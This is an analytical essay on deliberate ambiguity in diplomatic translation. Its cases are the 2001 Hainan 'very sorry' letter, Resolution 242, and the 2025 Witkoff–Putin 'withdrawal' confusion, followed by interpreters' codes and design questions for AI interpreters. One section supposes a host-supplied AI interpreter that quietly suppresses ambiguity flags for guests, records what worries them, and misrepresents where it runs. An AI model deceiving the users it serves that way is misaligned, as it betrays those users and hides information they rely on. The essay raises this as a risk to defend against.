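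At the State Department on 11 April, reporters asked the questions an interpreter might have asked. One asked how "very sorry" differed from an apology, according to CNN's transcript, *State Department Announces Planned Release of American Crewmembers* (2001). The spokesman, Philip Reeker, answered, "I'm going to leave that to you." Another reporter pointed out that China was announcing an apology and asked whether this mattered to the United States. Reeker replied that what mattered was that the crew was coming home. Asked about the word *baoqian*, he said he didn't speak Chinese and didn't know whether his own government had made a translation.

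These were clarification questions, and Reeker would not answer them because a plain answer would have ended the ambiguity.

In his memoir, published eight years later, Tang says he told Prueher in person that China was releasing the crew in view of a "letter of apology", and that Prueher "did not argue back". People's Daily Online's English summary from the day itself is more careful. It says Tang's reason was that the United States "has already said 'very sorry'". But a Chinese headline linked from the same page calls the document 致歉信, a letter of apology, so Chinese readers got an interpretation instead of the quoted American phrase that foreign readers saw.

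Both men's memories of the second "very sorry" later moved towards their own side's position. Prueher had written only that the entry and landing lacked verbal clearance. Johnson recalled regretting that the Chinese base had not received the plane's distress call, which makes the Chinese partly responsible. Tang recalled an apology for an intrusion and an unauthorised landing. These changes may be ordinary forgetting, since Johnson also got the dead pilot's name wrong.

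Many scholars have attributed the dispute to culture. Bethke (2016), in *Cultural Bias in the Perception of Foreign-Policy Events*, summarises their argument that Americans kept stressing the collision was an accident, while the Chinese cared more about the spying and the harm. But when he surveyed foreign-policy experts in both countries, they largely agreed about how hostile various border violations were, though he did not test apologies. The drafting history is better evidence against a simple misunderstanding, because the negotiators spent days arguing over particular words whose consequences they understood.

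### A note for both sides, or for one

Suppose that an AI system had translated the final draft for both delegations on 10 April and added a flag that everyone could see:

> "Very sorry" can express sympathy without accepting blame. Chinese expressions containing 歉 usually imply that the speaker is at fault.

The note is accurate, and it could have wrecked the agreement. Chinese officials would have had a written record from the talks that the apology they received might not be one. They might have felt they had to ask for *daoqian* again to protect themselves in case the note leaked. The Americans would then have had to confirm that they accepted no blame or let the implication stand. Time's article argues that the leeway between the languages was useful because Beijing had to convince its public that it had received an apology, while Washington had to avoid giving one.

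But the settlement did not depend on keeping the second reading secret. According to the White House's *Press Gaggle by Ari Fleischer* (2001), Chinese state television announced the outcome at about 6:30 a.m. Washington time, and the White House released the English letter some 40 minutes later. By early afternoon, while the crew was still on Hainan, American reporters were asking on live television about the Chinese words, but China went ahead with the release.

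The difference is that both governments could ignore newspaper reports that the letter had two readings. A flag raised during the talks by a system both sides were using would have been harder to ignore, because each delegation would have known that the other had seen it. The danger would have come less from the information itself than from the delegations having to respond to it during the talks.

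*Time* expected the Chinese press to give the embassy's translation little space, so many Chinese readers probably never learned how weak the American phrase could be. *From Collision to Diplomatic Compromise* (2022), a study of the news coverage, finds that media in both countries helped negotiate the phrase's meaning, partly through skilful translation. Openly agreed wording would have had to satisfy readers in both countries as well as the diplomats.

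A private flag to each side avoids much of this. On the Americans' copy, the interpreter could have warned that Chinese media would probably choose an expression implying fault and announce an apology. On the Chinese copy, it could have explained that English speakers say "very sorry for your loss" without accepting blame, so Washington would probably deny having apologised. Each side would then have known what the other was going to claim, and neither would have had to object.

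The negotiators would have learned little from these notes, since they had expert advisers and had argued over the words for days. The notes might have helped Reeker, who had to defend the letter without knowing whether a Chinese version existed. Such notes would help most when one party has missed the ambiguity.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether that has happened. After a 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, a German Marshall Fund commentary argued that China had "slipped a loaded phrase" into the White House statement, which described a relationship of "strategic stability". Pekingnology's *Beijing Did Not Simply "Write the Script"* replied that it was wrong to suggest the Americans did not know what they were doing. The phrase was a compromise if they did know; otherwise they had been outmanoeuvred, and a private note could have prevented it. Whether a system may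 give such advice depends on whom it works for.

The system also has to recognise that the ambiguity is deliberate. The letter alone would be weak evidence of this. The earlier drafts are much stronger evidence, because they show one side repeatedly asking for "apologise" and the other offering everything short of it. A system with access to those drafts has good reason not to flag the ambiguity to both delegations.

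The case for flagging the ambiguity is much simpler when the readers are historians or the newspaper-reading public, because they aren't negotiating and need to know that the wording is disputed. The English translator of Tang's memoir noted in a footnote that 歉意, the expression behind "very sorry" in the Chinese text, can also mean "apology". The one-line footnote put no agreement at risk.

A system translating Chinese news for such readers could also mistakenly turn *shenbiao qianyi* back into English as "deeply apologise". An American would then read that Prueher had used words he had spent days avoiding. When a passage quotes somebody who spoke or wrote in the target language, the system should find and use the original words. It can then flag that the Chinese version is stronger.

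### What an ambiguous text leaves for later

The two governments never agreed on whether the United States had apologised. American surveillance flights resumed on 7 May, according to Tang, and Bethke lists near-collisions between American and Chinese ships in the South China Sea in 2009 and 2013. Blaming the phrase "very sorry" for these events would be unfair, because the governments disagreed openly about whether the surveillance was lawful, and Prueher acknowledged in his letter that China would raise it at the April meeting. A plain apology might have strengthened China's argument, but refusing outright would have left the dispute unresolved and perhaps kept the crew on Hainan longer.

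Another phrase in the letter caused more trouble. The agenda for the meeting included "development of a plan for prompt return of the EP-3 aircraft". A reporter at Reeker's briefing wondered whether this was intentionally ambiguous, since it did not quite commit China to giving the plane back. It also did not specify what condition the plane would be in. Tang recounts that the Americans wanted to repair the plane and fly it home, while China insisted that it could not leave in one piece. American technicians eventually took it apart, and a chartered Russian transport carried the last load away on 3 July.

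Once the crew was home, neither side had to act on "very sorry", so each could keep its own reading indefinitely. But the phrase about the plane still required action, and the two sides had to negotiate again over how to move it.

UN Security Council Resolution 242 raised a much larger question of this kind. The Council adopted it unanimously on 22 November 1967, after Israel had captured land from Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War. The English text calls for "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has relied on the missing "the" before "territories" to argue that it need not leave all of them. The French text says *des territoires occupés*, where *des* is a contraction meaning "from the", so the natural reading is all the territories. It was hard to be as noncommittal in French as in English, because the alternative, *de territoires*,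 would have leaned towards "some territories".

In this case the second reading was public at the time. Before the vote, India's delegate told the Council that his government understood the text to require withdrawal from all the territories. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who had sponsored the draft, answered that each delegation spoke only for itself and that only the resolution would bind them. Every member then voted for the resolution. Stating one reading openly did not break the agreement, probably because nobody had to accept that reading. But the agreement did not settle how much land Israel had to leave, and governments still argue about it.

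Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers treaties that the parties have authenticated in several languages. Each version has equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails. Anyone interpreting the treaty presumes that its terms mean the same in every version. If the ordinary methods of interpretation cannot resolve a difference, they must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

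The rule applies at most by analogy, because a Security Council resolution is not a treaty and this one is older than the convention. Even then it gives no clear answer. One side can argue that full withdrawal is the only meaning that fits both texts, since the English allows full or partial withdrawal and the French allows only full. The other can reply that the Council negotiated mainly over the English text and that its drafters left out "the" on purpose. The resolution's aims support both arguments, since it rejects acquiring territory by war and also affirms each state's right to "secure and recognized boundaries".

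The Hainan letter was simpler in this respect because it was not a treaty and Prueher signed only an English text. Under Article 33, a translation is authentic only if the parties agree that it is. By the same logic, neither Chinese version could turn "very sorry" into a binding admission. Reeker's statement that "our letter is in English" sounded evasive, but it also protected the American position.

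An AI system therefore needs to know what legal status its translation will have. If only the original binds the parties, a second reading in the translation can cause political trouble but should not change anyone's obligations. If both versions will be authentic, the system is helping to write the agreement, and a difference such as *des territoires* may still matter decades later. The system should tell each government's drafters about the difference before the agreement is signed, so that if they decide to keep it, they know what the other side will be able to claim.

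## Moscow, August 2025: whom the interpreter works for

On 6 August 2025, Donald Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff spent about three hours in the Kremlin discussing the war in Ukraine with Vladimir Putin. Unlike the Hainan negotiators, who had days to argue over written drafts, Witkoff had only the conversation. Within two days, American and European officials were unsure whether Putin had offered to pull his troops out of two Ukrainian regions.

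Russia declared in 2022 that it had annexed Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, although it did not fully control any of them. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin's demand for full control of Ukrainian regions stalling peace* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg story that Witkoff asked Putin in April 2025 to accept a ceasefire along the front line, and that Putin insisted on full control of all four regions. A Russian withdrawal from Kherson and Zaporizhzhia would therefore have been a large concession. It would also have been well timed, because Trump had threatened to impose new sanctions or tariffs on 8 August if Putin did not agree to end the war.

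### What Putin reportedly offered

Trump and Witkoff briefed Ukrainian and European leaders by telephone, first on the day of the meeting. According to Axios' *Vance's U.K. talks yield "significant progress" ahead of Trump-Putin summit* (2025), some people on that first call thought Putin had given up his claim to Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. The next day Witkoff told senior officials that Putin had agreed only to freeze Russia's positions there.

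*The 'land swap' that wasn't*, a Reuters investigation (Slattery, Landay and Rinke, 2025), dates the claim and the correction a day later and attributes the mistake more directly to Witkoff. It reports that he indicated on 7 August that Putin was willing to withdraw from the two regions, and said on 8 August that Putin was not. American officials then described a smaller concession, that Russia would not demand formal Western recognition of the two regions as Russian. Reuters could not determine what the men had said in the Kremlin.

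Three other news organisations offered explanations, all from anonymous sources. Ukrainska Pravda's *Trump's envoy Witkoff may have misunderstood Putin's demands regarding ceasefire in Ukraine* summarises a report by the German tabloid Bild. According to Bild, when Putin spoke of a "peaceful withdrawal" from Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, he meant that Ukrainian troops should leave, but Witkoff thought he was offering to remove Russian ones. *Limits of Trump's diplomacy clear as Moscow balks at Ukraine plan*, by Zakrzewski, Belton and Birnbaum in The Washington Post, reports that Putin suggested halting Russian attacks in the two regions, which the Americans took as an offer to withdraw. *Did the White House Not Understand What Putin Was Really Offering?*, by Salama and Lemire in The Atlantic, reports that Putin offered to drop Russia's legal claim to the regions without mentioning the Russian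 soldiers stationed there, and that Witkoff never asked about them.

Bild, the Post and The Atlantic describe different mistakes. According to Bild, Witkoff was wrong about which army would move. The Post reported that he inferred more than Putin had offered, and The Atlantic that he overlooked an omission. The confusion may also have arisen after the meeting, since the people on the calls were hearing a summary from Witkoff, who speaks no Russian. Thomas Graham of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Post that Kremlin officials, too, worried that Witkoff sometimes misreported their position to Trump.

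In its replies to these reporters, the American government did not give its own account of the offer. The White House did not address the specific episodes in the Reuters story. One official told The Atlantic that it was "not in the national interest" to negotiate further in public, and another told the Post that Witkoff had spoken with Putin more often than the previous administration's experts had. The State Department denied only that Witkoff was out of step with Marco Rubio and Keith Kellogg, the envoy to Ukraine. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said on the day of the meeting that the two presidents had exchanged messages, according to Interfax (2025), but declined to give details until Trump had heard Witkoff's report.

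The effect of the confusion is hard to judge. Trump agreed to a summit after hearing from Witkoff, and he announced no new sanctions on 8 August. Witkoff corrected himself a week before the two presidents met in Alaska, but the summit went ahead. Babaiev's *Putin proposes ceasefire in two regions for Ukrainian withdrawal from Donbas* quotes an Axios reporter's source as saying that Putin again proposed at the summit to freeze the front in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. The misunderstanding may have helped Putin get past the 8 August deadline without new sanctions, but it probably did not decide whether the presidents met.

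### Whose troops?

The noun "withdrawal," unlike the verb "withdraw," needs no subject. "A peaceful withdrawal from Kherson" could therefore mean a withdrawal by Russian or Ukrainian troops, since both armies were in the region. The ambiguity is one of reference, because the listener knows what withdrawing is but not who is supposed to do it. Wang Yi's idiom raised a doubt about connotation, since everyone agreed that he was telling Rubio how to behave but disagreed about his attitude.

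None of these accounts quotes Putin in Russian. If he used *vyvod*, the ordinary Russian noun for pulling out troops, the original was as ambiguous as the English. An interpreter could then have translated it perfectly and passed on the ambiguity without noticing, which would have been the problem. A translator has to work hard to preserve both readings of *mokusatsu* or "very sorry", but here both could have survived by accident.

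Asking "Whose troops?" would probably have settled it. The question takes a second or two of a three-hour meeting, and a speaker loses no face by saying which army he means. Asking Wang Yi whether he meant to be rude is much more delicate. A longer question, "Would Russian troops leave Kherson and Zaporizhzhia?", would also have dealt with the Post's and The Atlantic's versions. But no phrase in The Atlantic's version was ambiguous, so a system that looks only for phrases with two readings would have had no reason to ask.

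Salama and Lemire write that Putin "conveniently" left the soldiers out. If he did so on purpose, he might have dodged the question, as the State Department's spokesman did in 2001. But even an evasive answer would have been useful to Witkoff, who was about to report a breakthrough to his president.

The question was worth asking even though Russia's public position suggested an answer, because governments change their positions. The Kyiv Independent's *Witkoff misunderstood Putin's Ukraine land swap offer, left European leaders 'startled'* (2025) points out that Russia had never publicly dropped its demand for all four regions. Putin therefore more likely meant that Ukraine should leave. But that October he suggested to Trump that he would surrender parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia in exchange for all of Donetsk, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Novaya Gazeta Europe's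 *Putin reportedly demands full control over Ukraine's Donetsk region in phone call* (2025). A system that relied on Russia's public position to settle Putin's meaning would have been right in August, as far as anyone outside the room can tell, but could have hidden a real offer in October.

European officials asked what the proposal meant for the two regions, and Babel's *Putin presented his ceasefire plan to the Trump administration* reports that they got no clear answer. By then they were asking Americans, who would have had to check with Moscow.

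### The interpreter and the note-taker

Two reports about Witkoff's meetings are easy to confuse. In May 2025, NBC News reported that he had relied on Kremlin interpreters at earlier meetings with Putin, which the American Translators Association lists as 11 February, 13 March and 11 April. *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports* (Fenbert, 2025) quotes the White House's reply that Witkoff "abides by all security protocols". For the Reuters report on 6 August, one source told Slattery and colleagues that Witkoff went without a State Department note-taker and so left without a record of Putin's precise proposals.

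It is not publicly known who interpreted on 6 August. The Kremlin's statement, as given in Aletihad's *Putin meets US envoy Witkoff* (2025), names Ushakov and Kirill Dmitriev, the head of a Russian state investment fund, but no interpreter. *Trump's interpreter was sent to talks at the Kremlin* (2026), from the Russian outlet Agentstvo, reports that an American translator flew to Moscow with Witkoff at some point after the scandal over the Kremlin interpreters, but gives no date. The August trip was Witkoff's first since 25 April, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Putin's meeting with Witkoff ends in Kremlin* (2025), and therefore his first since NBC's story. The American translator may have travelled with him then or on a later trip.

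The earlier meetings are therefore better evidence of the risk of borrowing the other side's interpreter than the August confusion, which should not be presented as proof of it. In Kremlin footage from that spring, Witkoff asks the woman who joins him at the table whether she is from the embassy, and seems satisfied. The investigative journalist Christo Grozev identified her as an employee of the Russian foreign ministry, according to The New Times' *At the negotiations in Moscow, the interpreter for Trump's special envoy* (2025). Witkoff apparently believed that the interpreter worked for his side.

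An interpreter can also help with the record. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, told NBC that after every meeting he questioned the American interpreter to check that everyone had heard correctly, which he could not have done with a Russian official. He also heard Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meetings and found that "the language is never the same". When each side brings an interpreter, such differences can alert a delegation to a doubtful phrase. Agentstvo found that both sides had an interpreter in the room when Witkoff returned to the Kremlin in January 2026. Axios' *Witkoff and Kushner meet with Putin about ending Ukraine war* (2026) reports that officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Treasury joined him there for a later meeting.

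### Who sees a flag

If the interpreter on 6 August had noticed the missing subject, an own-side interpreter could have quietly told Witkoff, "He hasn't said whose troops," without Putin learning of the doubt. Witkoff could then have asked outright, or said "So the Ukrainians would leave" and waited for a correction. If he had ignored the warning, the interpreter could still have mentioned the missing subject afterwards to whoever was writing up the meeting.

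A Kremlin interpreter could have noticed the same gap, but Witkoff would have learned of it only if the interpreter chose to tell him. Even an honest interpreter might have left him out by asking Putin in Russian to clear up the doubt. A Western official told NBC that Witkoff could not follow anything the Russians said among themselves.

An interpreter hired by both sides may have to raise doubts in front of everyone, because professional duties of confidentiality and impartiality make it awkward to whisper to one party. This works for a question like "Whose troops?" but badly for a doubt about tone or blame, as the Hainan letter suggests. Asking openly can also reveal what the recipient is thinking. If Witkoff asks whether Russian troops will leave, Putin learns that the Americans consider this possible and perhaps hope for it. A question from a shared interpreter reveals less, because Putin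 cannot tell whether Witkoff had the same doubt.

*When Words Are Weapons*, a blog post by an interpreter (rpstranslations, 2025), describes a delegation's own interpreter as an "internal witness" who guards against manipulation. That describes the job fairly, but loyalty does not guarantee accuracy. An own-side interpreter may keep quiet when the boss clearly wants good news. Rosenbluh's imaginary private faced similar pressure from a colonel who wanted no doubts.

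### The Washington–Moscow hotline

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a text hotline on which neither had to rely on the other's translators. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow would send its messages in Russian and Washington in English. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment for its own language, so the recipient would get the sender's exact words.

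The memorandum does not specify who translates, but later accounts agree that the recipient did. IEEE-USA (2018) states that each side was responsible for translating the messages it received. The Russian outlet Gateway to Russia, in *How did the Washington-Moscow hotline come about?*, also places the translators at the receiving end, and adds that the planners avoided voice because they thought people could misunderstand it. In *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (Vergun, 2013), Glenn Nordin, who worked at the American terminal from 1963 to 1966, describes his job as translating Moscow's Russian text into English. His team had two translators and a teletype operator.

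With this arrangement, the recipient's translator can see that a noun has no subject and attach a note to the translation. The sender can't remove the note or find out that it exists. The recipient also keeps the original, so a second translator can check the translation.

The sender gives up control in return. Moscow could not check how Nordin's team rendered its messages, and the team could not ask in person what a phrase meant. Any question would have had to go back over the link as a message between governments, which takes time and reveals the doubt. Recipients can also choose the reading that suits them, as Chinese state media did with "very sorry". Nordin warned that a message "can shift with the translator's biases". A sender worried about this could attach its own translation, and any differences would show the recipient's translators which passages to check.

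### When one side supplies the system

If the host of a summit provides an AI interpreter for both delegations, the guests are in much the same position as Witkoff with a Kremlin interpreter. The host could set the system to flag ambiguous phrases freely for its own delegation but rarely for the guests, who would still hear fluent sentences and have no reason to suspect anything. One software setting can suppress every flag, whereas a human interpreter has to decide to keep quiet each time and might be unwilling to when a phrase is important.

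The host could also learn what worries the guests if the system records which notes they open and which sentences they ask to hear again. Even an honest host may supply a model with a national slant from its training. A guest who asks where the interpreter comes from, as Witkoff did, may get a misleading answer, because a familiar company's system can run on a server that the host controls.

In 1963 each side of the hotline could accept machines from the other partly because the machines printed the sender's text without translating it. Delegations meeting in person could divide the work similarly. The host can provide microphones and a transcript in the original language, while each delegation runs its own translation system on its own equipment. A flag would then go to the delegation that has to act on the translation, and the other side could neither block it nor see who reads it. The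 host could still tamper with the transcript, so the guests should also make their own from what they hear in the room.

Each system could also check its own side's words. A Russian system could have alerted Putin privately that his phrase did not specify whose troops would withdraw, and he could have added the missing word or chosen to leave it out. Accidental ambiguities are easiest to catch at this point because the other side never has to ask about them.

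Some governments lack a good system for the languages they need, so two delegations may have to share one. They should agree beforehand on what it may ask aloud, and it should follow the same rules for showing flags to each side. Missing subjects, dates and place names are good things to ask about aloud, because a plain answer usually settles them and asking doesn't imply that anyone did anything wrong. Doubts about tone are better left to each delegation's own advisers.

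An AI interpreter should flag ambiguous phrases to others in the delegation as well as the negotiator. Rubio and Kellogg did not at first know some details of the Moscow meeting, according to Slattery and colleagues. If they had received a list of ambiguous phrases that evening, one of them might have asked whose troops Putin meant before the allies heard about a withdrawal. But the list would also be a record of a secret conversation, so foreign intelligence services would want to steal it and some negotiators would rather not have it.

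## What interpreters' professional codes say about doubtful meaning

An interpreter's employer largely decides who can be told about a doubtful phrase. Professional ethics govern what the interpreter may do about it, and associations and courts have written rules on this, mostly for work other than diplomacy. Iliescu Gheorghiu, in *A taxonomic analysis proposal for research in Diplomatic Interpreting*, describes diplomatic interpreting as a small niche that degree courses leave out, so the nearest rules are those for conference, court and hospital interpreting.

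In *Rules of Professional Conduct*, Viezzi compares codes from several of these settings and sees a fundamental unity in what interpreters do. That is probably true of the skill, but speakers' wishes differ more. A doctor and a patient both want an ambiguous word clarified, whereas a foreign minister may have chosen it because it is ambiguous.

### Five texts compared

Members of the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) work under its *Code of professional ethics* (2014, revised 2018). ACCESS NL's *Interpreting Justice* quotes the declaration that interpreters had to make at the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Many American state courts use versions of one model code, such as the *Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Oregon Courts*. For American hospitals, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) issued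 the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005). In the newest text, *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026), the Council of Europe commission CEPEJ advises judges on working with interpreters.

| Text | Accuracy | Doubtful meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of professional ethics* (AIIC) | no article | no article |
| Yugoslavia tribunal's declaration, from ACCESS NL | "greatest fidelity and accuracy" to "the wording used" | no mention |
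| *Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Oregon Courts* | alter, omit and add nothing | interpret "without explanation" |
| NCIHC | correct mistakes as soon as possible | ask, and tell all parties who is asking |
| CEPEJ | keep pauses, hesitations and false starts | the speaker clarifies, on the record |

The gaps in AIIC's code are surprising, since its members work at international meetings. The code binds them to "the strictest secrecy", forbids them to take work they are not qualified for, and regulates their conduct towards colleagues and their working conditions. It has no article on impartiality either. AIIC's separate Professional Standards cover working conditions and interpreters' health, according to AIIC's *Basic texts and governance*. A member therefore breaks no specific article by committing to one rendering of 好自为之 or by flagging the idiom, but must work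 "with all due professionalism" in either case.

One of AIIC's working conditions helps with ambiguity by obliging members to require documents in advance and request a briefing whenever appropriate. An interpreter who knows before a summit that "strategic stability" is a loaded phrase can prepare a rendering and agree with the delegation on how to handle it.

The words "without explanation" in the Oregon rule seem to forbid the kind of note that Rosenbluh wanted for *mokusatsu*. The commentary gives two purposes for the rule, an English record of precisely what the person said and "an equal footing with those who understand English", and concludes that interpreters must conserve every element of information. A native listener hears both readings of an ambiguous phrase, so a rendering that removes one puts the foreign listener at a disadvantage. A note gives the foreign listener more information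 than the native listener received. Equal footing therefore favours preserving the ambiguity over choosing one reading or adding a note.

That conclusion carries less authority than the rule itself. The model code that Delaware Courts publishes uses "shall" only for the binding principles and "should" in the commentary, for behaviour that illustrates them. Courts can also make it harder to preserve ambiguity. Indiana Courts' rule forbids paraphrasing, which is sometimes the only way to keep two readings open.

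CEPEJ deals with ambiguity most directly. Its tenth guideline covers statements that are unclear or open to more than one interpretation, and lists vague references, unclear pronouns and culturally dependent expressions among the causes. It says interpreters cannot resolve these without risking assumptions or altering the meaning. The document's overview tells courts not to expect interpreters to "silently resolve" unclear content, which could perhaps allow an interpreter to choose a reading and announce the choice. The full guideline omits "silently", so only the speaker can choose. A later paragraph supports this stricter version by requiring that any clarification "be attributed to the speaker".

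### How an interpreter asks

Interpreters normally say "I" on the speaker's behalf. If an interpreter broke off to say "I did not understand", listeners could think the minister was admitting it. To avoid this, NCIHC has the interpreter tell everyone, "I, the interpreter, did not understand", and then announce that a question is coming.

Suppose a minister says "We will answer this attack", and the other language has no word that covers both a statement and a missile strike. The interpreter tells both delegations that the interpreter needs to check a word, asks the minister what kind of "answer" he means, and translates the question and his reply for the other side. If he replies only "a proportionate one", the interpreter passes that on and does not press him. The interpreter then goes back to speaking as the minister, using "I" for him.

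An interpreter who interrupts to clarify a speaker's meaning should interpret both the question and the reply, because otherwise one delegation can't follow the conversation. NCIHC's *Effective Communication*, part of a draft revision of its code, calls for interpreters to tell all parties what anyone says during such an interruption.

If the interpreter asks, "Do you mean a statement or a strike?", the minister can answer easily, but the interpreter has introduced the word "strike" when nobody else had used it. Asking "What kind of answer?" avoids this and lets the minister stay vague.

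NCIHC's formula doesn't quite fit an ambiguous phrase, since the interpreter has understood it well enough to see two meanings. It is still useful because it puts the fault on the interpreter rather than the speaker. Diplomatic interpreters are used to taking the blame. *The Different Aspects of Diplomatic Mediation* (Akgün and Yetkin Karakoç, 2024) describes them as convenient scapegoats when talks go badly, and quotes the memoir of Harry Obst, who interpreted for seven American presidents and called interpreters "handy lightning rods". An AI system can be truthful and avoid blaming anyone by saying "The translation needs one more detail".

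In court, a judge can insist that a witness clarify an unclear statement, because the judgment may depend on it. CEPEJ gives the example of a witness who points at a photograph and says "It happened right there." The judge asks him to put the place into words, he says that it was the entrance to the parking area, and the interpreter renders that answer. No one has this authority over two foreign ministers, and either of them may decline to be clearer.

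Under the draft revision of the hospital code, interpreters consider before stepping in whether the parties could resolve a problem themselves if the interpreting continued. In diplomacy, this would mean preserving an ambiguity where possible and leaving the other delegation to ask about it or let it pass.

### The interpreter as a channel

The best case for committing treats the interpreter as a conduit. Bartłomiejczyk, who studies how interpreters handle impoliteness, says that under this model an interpreter must always pass on everything the speaker meant, without distorting it. The minister chose the words and has to answer for them, so the other side must be able to trust that everything it hears comes from him. If the interpreter adds remarks, listeners have to work out whose words they are hearing.

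Interrupting to ask about a phrase also changes the conversation, because it shows the minister that the phrase attracted notice and gives him time to reconsider it. He would not have had that time with a listener who spoke his language. Notes turn into advice, because someone has to decide which of the day's many slightly doubtful phrases deserve one and which reading to put first. An interpreter who had told Rubio that Wang's idiom could be a reprimand might have obliged him to react to an insult he would have preferred to miss. CEPEJ draws the same boundary for courts, where interpreters do not advise the parties or mediate between them, and warns that unclear roles can lead to unintended bias and private side conversations.

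This is a good argument against unnecessary notes, but it doesn't justify committing to one reading when the target language forces a choice, because the interpreter then influences the meaning whether or not anybody is told. Reducing two readings to one is an omission, and the Oregon rule forbids omissions as plainly as it forbids explanations. An interpreter who takes the channel model seriously should therefore look for a rendering that preserves both readings and, if there is none, ask the speaker. The interpreter should commit to one reading only when there is no time for either, as often happens in simultaneous interpreting.

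In practice, interpreters often change a speaker's tone. Bartłomiejczyk found that Polish interpreters kept the effect of only 22.87% of impolite passages, softened 62.46% and removed 10.24%. They strengthened the remaining 4.44%, almost always to make up for something they had softened elsewhere in the same speech.

These figures show that the channel model's rule does not reliably predict what listeners hear. If professionals soften or drop nearly three-quarters of impolite passages, a delegation cannot conclude from a courteous rendering that the original was courteous. A translation model trained on recordings of human interpreters is likely to do the same. However, the figures don't show how interpreters treat ambiguous phrases, and a defender of the channel model could reply that the interpreters were breaking the rule.

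In *Lost in Translation*, Karton argues that errors are inherent in interpreting testimony at international criminal tribunals and that translated language is indeterminate, so some verdicts may rest on faulty findings of fact. If he is right, a court is mistaken to treat the interpreter's words as the witness's own, even when the interpreter is excellent.

Interpreters also decide how literal to be. Ahmed El Khamloussy, who interprets at the International Criminal Court, renders every hedge and filler in a witness's testimony, according to NAJIT's *Interpreting for Crimes Against Humanity*. When judges and lawyers speak, he follows the norms of conference interpreting and aims for natural, elegant speech. A diplomat's statement of position probably needs the same treatment as testimony. In "we do not at present intend to withdraw", "at present" may be the whole message, and an interpreter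 aiming for elegance could easily drop it.

Diplomats also use interpreters as more than a channel. Akgün and Yetkin Karakoç point out that leaders who share a language often bring interpreters anyway, partly because consecutive interpreting gives them time to think. A pause for a question may therefore do less harm to a negotiation than the channel argument assumes. Their evidence comes from press stories, earlier writing and their own work as interpreters, so it shows that leaders do this but not how often.

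### From human practice to machine requirements

In *Toward Machine Interpreting*, a 2025 review of other people's research, Sperber, de Seyssel and two colleagues at Apple tried to turn what is known about human interpreters into goals for speech translation systems. Following the scholar Franz Pöchhacker, they defined interpreting by its immediacy, embodiment and agency. Immediacy means working in real time. Embodiment means being in a particular place and using what one can see there. Agency means being free to choose among actions such as explaining a term, asking the speaker a question or refusing to interpret when the sound is too poor. They judged that machines met interpreters' standards only for immediacy.

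Sperber and colleagues take a sequence of steps for handling doubt from Roderick Jones's handbook on conference interpreting. The interpreter first tries to get the phrase exactly right. If the doubt concerns a minor detail, the interpreter simplifies or generalises. If it concerns something important, the interpreter asks the speaker, which is usually possible only in consecutive mode, or else admits failure. When failures become frequent, the interpreter warns the audience or even stops until conditions improve.

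A developer could program most of this, but the sequence starts only when the interpreter feels unsure. An interpreter who hears "very sorry" clearly and knows both of its meanings does not feel unsure. The sequence also wouldn't start for a model that gives one rendering a probability of 99% because its training texts nearly always used it. The paper's example of admitting doubt, "Speaker may have said 'revenue'", concerns a word that the interpreter may have misheard. A system for diplomats would need a separate check for second meanings, as well as an estimate of whether it had heard and translated the words correctly.

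Sperber and colleagues, following Jones, hold that faithful interpreters should convey what a speaker means, even where it differs from what the speaker says. Their examples include bringing out hidden accusations and stating the speaker's intention outright, as in "said the speaker jokingly". An interpreter who did this with Wang Yi's idiom could render it as "I am warning you", which would remove the courtesy he may have wanted. The Yugoslavia tribunal's interpreters promised to be faithful to the speaker's wording, which is a safer standard for diplomacy.

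Sperber and colleagues add that interpreters must leave deliberate speech unchanged, including flawed arguments, impoliteness and dishonesty. This rule should also protect deliberate ambiguity, but the system would have to recognise that the ambiguity was deliberate. Sperber and colleagues accept that choosing when to apply each technique may be the biggest challenge.

They are also unsure whether machines should silently correct slips, as good interpreters do, for instance by changing "million" to "billion" when the context makes the speaker's meaning obvious. Users who accept this from a person might reject it from a machine, or accept it only with a notice on the screen. In a negotiation, it seems that a delegation should get at least that notice, because the apparent slip could be a new offer and the delegation would otherwise never learn that the system had changed the number.

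Part of the channel argument does not apply to a flag on a screen, because the flag need not interrupt anybody. But it is still a kind of advice, since the system selects which phrase to mark. The paper offers little guidance on that choice, partly because it concentrates on conference speeches and leaves aside dialogue interpreting, where two people take turns talking and the interpreter can more easily ask the speaker questions.

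### What carries over to a machine

Several of the human rules need only small changes for an AI system. The system can use a different voice or a mark on the screen when it speaks for itself. It can interpret its own questions for both sides and correct its errors as soon as it finds them. It can also read the documents that AIIC's members ask for in advance. Earlier drafts, like those of the Hainan letter, would help it recognise deliberate ambiguity. CEPEJ suggests that the judge explain the interpreter's role at the start of a hearing and expressly authorise requests for clarification. If two delegations that share a system give it the same permission, its first question will not look like a comment on the speaker.

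AIIC's rule that members turn down work they are not qualified for should also apply to AI systems. A system that performs well on trade talks in Spanish may never have been tested on military threats in Korean, and it should tell users so before the meeting. Human interpreters can point to training and examinations. For courts, CEPEJ recommends recognised training, preferably at a university, and refers to two standards, ISO 20228 on legal interpreting and ISO 18841 on interpreting in general. The equivalent for an AI system would be test results for the languages and subject of the meeting.

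Secrecy is harder to transfer to a machine. A human interpreter can keep a promise of secrecy alone, but a system's secrecy depends on where it runs, what it stores and who can read the records. Secrecy also conflicts with recording, a sensible safeguard. Where the law permits recordings, CEPEJ wants them to capture both the original speech and the interpreter's version so that the two can be compared. Diplomats would want the same check on a machine, but spies would want the recording at least as much as a list of flagged phrases.

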